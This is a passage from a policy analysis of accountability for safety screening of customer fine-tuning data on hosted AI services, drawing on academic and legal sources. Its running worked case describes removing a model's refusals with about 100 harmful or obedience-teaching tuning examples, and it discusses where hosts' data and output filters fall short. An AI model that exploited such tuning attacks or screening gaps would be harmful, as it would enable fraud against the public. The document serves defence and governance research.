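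Azure's checks will matter more after January 2027, when OpenAI closes its own tuning service to new jobs. Microsoft is still expanding its service. In April, it announced that customers could tune OpenAI's o4-mini from at least 13 Azure regions at lower prices (Microsoft, 2026).

On Bedrock, the customer would learn about AWS's tests only if the job failed. If the job succeeded, AWS might still notice harmful use, but would have little history to examine. In the autumn 2026 version of its abuse detection page, AWS lists the models whose prompts and outputs it stores to detect abuse. Claude 3 Haiku isn't on the list, and AWS specifically exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. For these models, AWS provides only for storing suspected child sexual abuse material.

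On none of the four routes does a host face a penalty under its own documents for missing the file.

### The case for a gap

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it harder to hold anyone to account. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies her argument to machine learning. In her account, people are to blame for a harm if their faulty actions caused it, and they are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. The "problem of many hands", which Bovens also describes, can hide whose faulty actions caused the harm.

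Nissenbaum found this problem at several levels. Within a company, there may be no one person in charge of every decision about a program, and different groups of engineers write its parts. The program also relies on other companies' software and on hardware that can fail. Cooper and colleagues add that a machine learning system often contains a ready-made model, itself built by many people. In the Bedrock case, Anthropic's staff decided how to train Claude to refuse, AWS's engineers decided what to check, and someone at the customer compiled the file. If the tuned model then helps a fraudster, each can point to something another party did.

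Two of the other barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum described are relevant here. Software companies treat bugs as inevitable, and they keep control of their products while using their terms of service to deny liability. Thinking Machines Lab's terms fit the second pattern, since they give the company the right to monitor customers' content but don't oblige it to. Cooper and colleagues observe that as tools improve, an error that everyone once accepted can become negligence. This may be happening with the loss of refusals during tuning, which surprised researchers in 2023. A host that ignores the problem now would find it harder to claim that it was unexpected.

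Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is to solve. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine categories of conditions under which it considers accountability for AI unachievable, and the themes within them include supply chains that cross organisations. Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful, describing the tracing of harms from ready-made models as an "addressable technical challenge". The worked case supports them, because it involves only a few companies and the training file would explain much of the damage. But the file may no longer exist, since Bedrock doesn't keep it after the job and a customer can delete it from Azure. Poor record-keeping also contributes to what *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another.

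Interviews with engineers suggest how such a gap can persist without anyone planning it. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who work on AI, including employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. They recruited them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals from other participants. Most interviews lasted about an hour, and the researchers met weekly to discuss the themes that emerged.

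The participants acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but they almost always saw preventing it as the job of someone else in the chain. One engineer, who built translation demos from existing components, placed "the final responsibility" with the client that deployed the service. Another participant compared the work to making a machine that makes pipes, which somebody else turns into gun barrels. Widder and Nafus didn't think the translation engineer was making excuses. They also noticed that participants often used the passive voice for decisions they could have made differently, much as Microsoft writes that "your data is evaluated".

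The interviews also help explain why some risks get more attention than others. Engineers dealt with privacy and narrow forms of bias because laws or scandals had made these problems familiar and each could be treated as a self-contained task. Other ethical work often went to contractors or didn't get done. Similarly, AWS's planning advice on training data covers privacy in detail but has almost nothing on harmful content.

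The study was small and relied partly on personal contacts, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. The interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT and weren't about hosted tuning. They show what engineers believed about their duties, which may differ from what their employers checked. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026) still cites the study to argue that companies may take responsibility only for the components they control and ignore harm elsewhere.

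Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, extend the many-hands problem to separate companies connected by flows of data. They argue that usually no company controls the whole chain, and that each can see only one or two steps beyond itself. They call this limit the "accountability horizon". A company that can't see past it may not know whom to ask for an explanation, or to whom it might owe one.

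They also argue that companies selling AI as a service arrange these chains to their own advantage. Such companies give small customers standard contracts and make few checks on customers' identities or intentions. They reserve the right to change or withdraw a service while disclaiming responsibility for what people do with it. An earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (Cobbe and Singh, 2021), describes these companies as powerful because so many applications depend on them, and examines whether EU law protects them from liability for customers' illegal use.

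The worked case fits the argument about contracts better than the argument about visibility. Anthropic and Meta don't screen the customer's file on these routes because they can't see it. But the host deals directly with the customer, its software reads every example, and it runs the finished model, so if it doesn't screen the file, lack of visibility isn't the reason. Cobbe and colleagues accept that it may sometimes be right to hold a single organisation to account, and the host is a plausible candidate for screening.

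### Whether contracts and checks on use are enough

Hosts can reply that there is no gap in accountability, because the customer has accepted responsibility by contract. EU data protection law partly supports them. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the EU's highest court has held that organisations can't escape their data protection duties by using someone else's platform. But the same court looks at who actually influences the processing of personal data, regardless of the contract, and it has held organisations responsible for data they couldn't access. By analogy, a contract can confirm that the customer is responsible for a training file without proving that the host has no responsibility.

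Such a contract, like Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, gives a solvent firm a reason to check its file, but the firm may not realise there is anything to look for. Qi and colleagues give the example of a customer who fine-tunes a chatbot for high school students and assumes its original safety training will survive.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why the organisation that finally uses an AI system may not know about a risk. Suppliers may keep the risk confidential or be unaware of it, or it may arise only when different companies' technologies interact. Tuning can cause accidental damage in this last way, because an everyday dataset and a well-trained model can each seem safe until someone combines them.

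The contract does little to deter a fraudster or to help the person who receives the phishing message. In Bovens's terms, the host acts as the forum, because it can question the customer and suspend the account. It does both in private, and the contract doesn't require the host to explain its own failure to anyone.

Another defence is that a host doesn't need to read the training file if it monitors what the model does. A hosted model causes most of its harm through its answers, which the host can check. Output filters can also catch damage from training examples that look innocent, such as those about obedience. This is a strong argument for monitoring use, but data screening isn't redundant, because the two checks fail in different ways.

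For illustration, suppose a data filter has a 5% chance of recognising each harmful example, independently of the others. The chance that it recognises at least one of the 100 is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

Even a much more accurate output filter could let a lot of harm through. If it blocked 95% of harmful answers, a fraudster who requested 1,000 phishing messages would receive about 50.

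This comparison makes data screening look more effective than it is. The harmful examples in a file often resemble one another, so a filter that misses one may miss them all. A host that rejected every file with even one flagged example would also turn away many honest customers. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per example, about 63% of clean files with 1,000 examples would contain at least one false alarm. The host could reject only files with at least ten flagged examples, but the filter would then have to detect far more than 5% of the harmful ones.

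Relying on output checks also assumes that someone will run them, which AWS doesn't promise to do. On its security blog, AWS suggests that customers can add further input checks of their own, but a fraudster is unlikely to add them.

### Whether privacy or secrecy explains the silence

Software can screen a customer's file without storing it, as Microsoft's check on Azure shows. A host's promise to protect customers' data is therefore a better argument against letting its staff read the file, or sending it to the developer, than against automated screening.

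Hosts may also screen training data without announcing it. AWS's error message shows that a check can exist even when the host's pages on responsibility and abuse don't mention it. Hosts have some reason to be discreet, since a detailed list of forbidden content would help attackers. Qi and colleagues predicted a cat-and-mouse game in which hosts improve their filters and attackers write subtler examples. Whether a check works also matters more for protecting the public than whether the host announces it.

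But a host can announce that it screens data without explaining exactly how. Microsoft, for example, names its four categories but keeps its thresholds private. Unannounced screening may reduce harm, but it doesn't make the host publicly accountable. The host can stop screening without anyone noticing, customers don't know whether they need to scan their own files, and a regulator is unlikely to ask why a check failed if it doesn't know the check exists.

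### Duties under the law

Courts and regulators can hold a host responsible whatever its documents say. In the Capital One and Snowflake cases, US judges let consumers pursue negligence claims against both the host and its customers, although each host had published a division of duties. Regulators can also penalise a company that only carried harmful content. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* notes that the US Federal Communications Commission fined the phone company Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Joe Biden.

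It is harder to predict what a court would decide about a tuned model. *Built to Blame*, an analysis by the US law firm Epstein Becker Green, describes a debate over whether to treat AI as a product or a service. If a court treated it as a product, it would look for a defective design or inadequate warnings. In the worked case, it might ask whether a tuning service is defective if 100 examples can remove a model's refusals. If the court treated AI as a service, it would look at the companies' conduct and might ask whether a reasonable host would have screened the file.

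English law is also unsettled. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has published a draft statement on how existing law might apply to harm from AI. According to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, the draft's examples could guide businesses and judges, but the courts will decide who is liable.

The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models duties such as supplying documentation and, for models with systemic risk, carrying out evaluations. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) note that the Act recognises that a company can turn a model into a new one by modifying or fine-tuning it. Such a company could therefore take on a provider's duties. But in March 2025 they reported that the EU's AI Office expected the rules to cover very few such companies. A customer who tunes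 a model on 1,000 examples is unlikely to be among them.

Other laws apply to particular kinds of training data or models. Williams and colleagues mention EU data protection law, which covers personal data in a tuning file, and a UK bill to criminalise AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Neither deals with the 100 phishing examples, although the resulting fraud would be a crime in most countries.

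Someone could therefore be held legally responsible for the harm in the worked case, but the law doesn't clearly require anyone to screen the file beforehand. A victim who traced the message to a tuned model and its host would still have to persuade a court that the host should have acted. Cooper and colleagues describe standards of care as a baseline for judging whether someone's conduct fell short. Without a settled standard for screening, the victim and the host could argue at length about what a reasonable host does. Microsoft's documentation might help the victim, because it shows that at least one large host considers screening practical.

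### What the evidence supports on each route

Three situations are easy to confuse: no company screens the file, a company screens it but hasn't publicly committed to doing so, and a company says it screens the file but outsiders can't verify the claim.

Microsoft says it screens training data on Azure, but outsiders can verify this only in part. Cohen and Ayala both saw the check reject their files, which is good evidence that it exists. Customers can't see the thresholds, though, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how many harmful files pass.

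For Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock, AWS appears to have screened the data without committing to do so. AWS is unlikely to have written an error message about automated tests if it never ran them. It is unclear whether AWS also screened data for other models.

The evidence doesn't show which situation applies to Gemini on Google's cloud, because the three pages in the table aren't where Google would be most likely to describe such a check.

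Together AI comes closest to a case where no company screens the file. Its guide to preparing data mentions only format checks, although a warning about any check for harmful content would naturally belong there. Still, its terms allow it to monitor use, so it could be running a check it hasn't described. The same is true of Thinking Machines Lab.

None of this proves that a harmful file would go unscreened on any route, but the evidence about what the hosts publicly commit to is firmer. Of the four hosts, only Microsoft names itself in the documents compared here as the party that screens for harmful content, and it sets no consequence for itself if the check fails.

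### Proposals for assigning the duty

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution to a risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. The organisation using the AI would remain primarily responsible. In the worked case, these criteria point to different parties. The customer contributed the 100 examples and is most likely to know why they are there. The host controls the training and can stop it. The developer knows how it trained the model to refuse.

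Like CoSAI's chart, the proposal would therefore work best if it gave each party a separate task and assigned screening to the host. Screening matters most when the customer is a fraudster, because the customer won't report the problem and the developer can't see the file. But the host might screen properly and still miss examples that teach obedience without any toxic text.

Williams and colleagues consider placing duties on "downstream" developers, their term for anyone who modifies another company's model. Governments could require these developers to test a tuned model for dangerous capabilities and report incidents. A broad enough test would probably show a careless firm that its chatbot now writes phishing messages, but a fraudster would ignore the rule. There are also a great many downstream developers, and small firms may lack the money or the information about the original model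 to test their modified versions well.

Governments could instead require the original developers to add safeguards or limit what customers can modify. Anthropic may already have required screening on Bedrock, and OpenAI could ask the same of Microsoft. Meta has less influence over Llama because anyone can download it. Williams and colleagues warn that such rules could make developers too restrictive and leave regulators unable to act directly when a developer's measures fail.

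A lighter approach would be to clarify how existing liability law applies, or to publish voluntary guidance. Guidance wouldn't stop the fraudster, but if it recommended that hosts screen tuning data, a court could use it as evidence of what a reasonable host does, which might help the victim.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance and including the risks of modification in any rules for original developers. They would add duties for customers only where customers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. But hosts do not fit neatly into the categories of original and downstream developers. In the worked case, Together AI neither created Llama nor chose the 100 examples. A rule would have to mention hosts specifically to make sure that Together screened the file.

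*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, suggests that policymakers consider how a company releases its AI system when they decide who should address potential harms. This separates Llama from the other three routes. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini stay on computers that a host controls, so the developer and host can agree on a check before they offer tuning. With Llama, the duty to check would have to fall on whichever host the customer chose. If the customer downloaded Llama and tuned it privately, no host could screen the training file.

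Cobbe and colleagues suggest that AI companies could adopt "know your customer" checks, which banks use to establish who their clients are. The checks would make it harder for a fraudster to open an anonymous account and would give investigators a name to pursue. The host would also learn why a customer needed violent examples, which could help a firm like Ayala's that wants to train a classifier. The checks wouldn't find harmful examples in a careless firm's file, and they could be expensive for a host with many small customers. One of Widder and Nafus's participants said his company had met most of its customers in person, but that this "doesn't scale".

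Stricter liability would give hosts a financial reason to screen, regardless of their documentation. A review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper in Jotwell, an online law journal, notes that the many-hands problem has already prompted arguments for strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, considers products liability one of the most promising approaches because it focuses on defects in the AI product itself. In the worked case, the victim might not have to prove that the host was careless, but would still have to trace the phishing message to the tuned model. A court would also have to decide whose product the model was.

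Better records would make that tracing easier. Widder and Nafus suggest that each company in a chain could add to a model card, a document that describes a model's uses and limitations. The customer could record where the 1,000 examples came from, and the host could record which checks the file and the finished model had passed. A fraudster could lie about the examples but couldn't alter the host's entry if the host controlled it. Investigators would learn more from this record than from Azure's log, which gives only the verdict.

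Widder and Nafus also suggest that customers should routinely question their suppliers and back the answers with contractual obligations. A bank choosing between two hosts could ask each whether it screens tuning data, what it looks for and what happens if it misses something, then write the answers into its contract. A small firm would have less power to negotiate, but it could still ask these questions before uploading a file.
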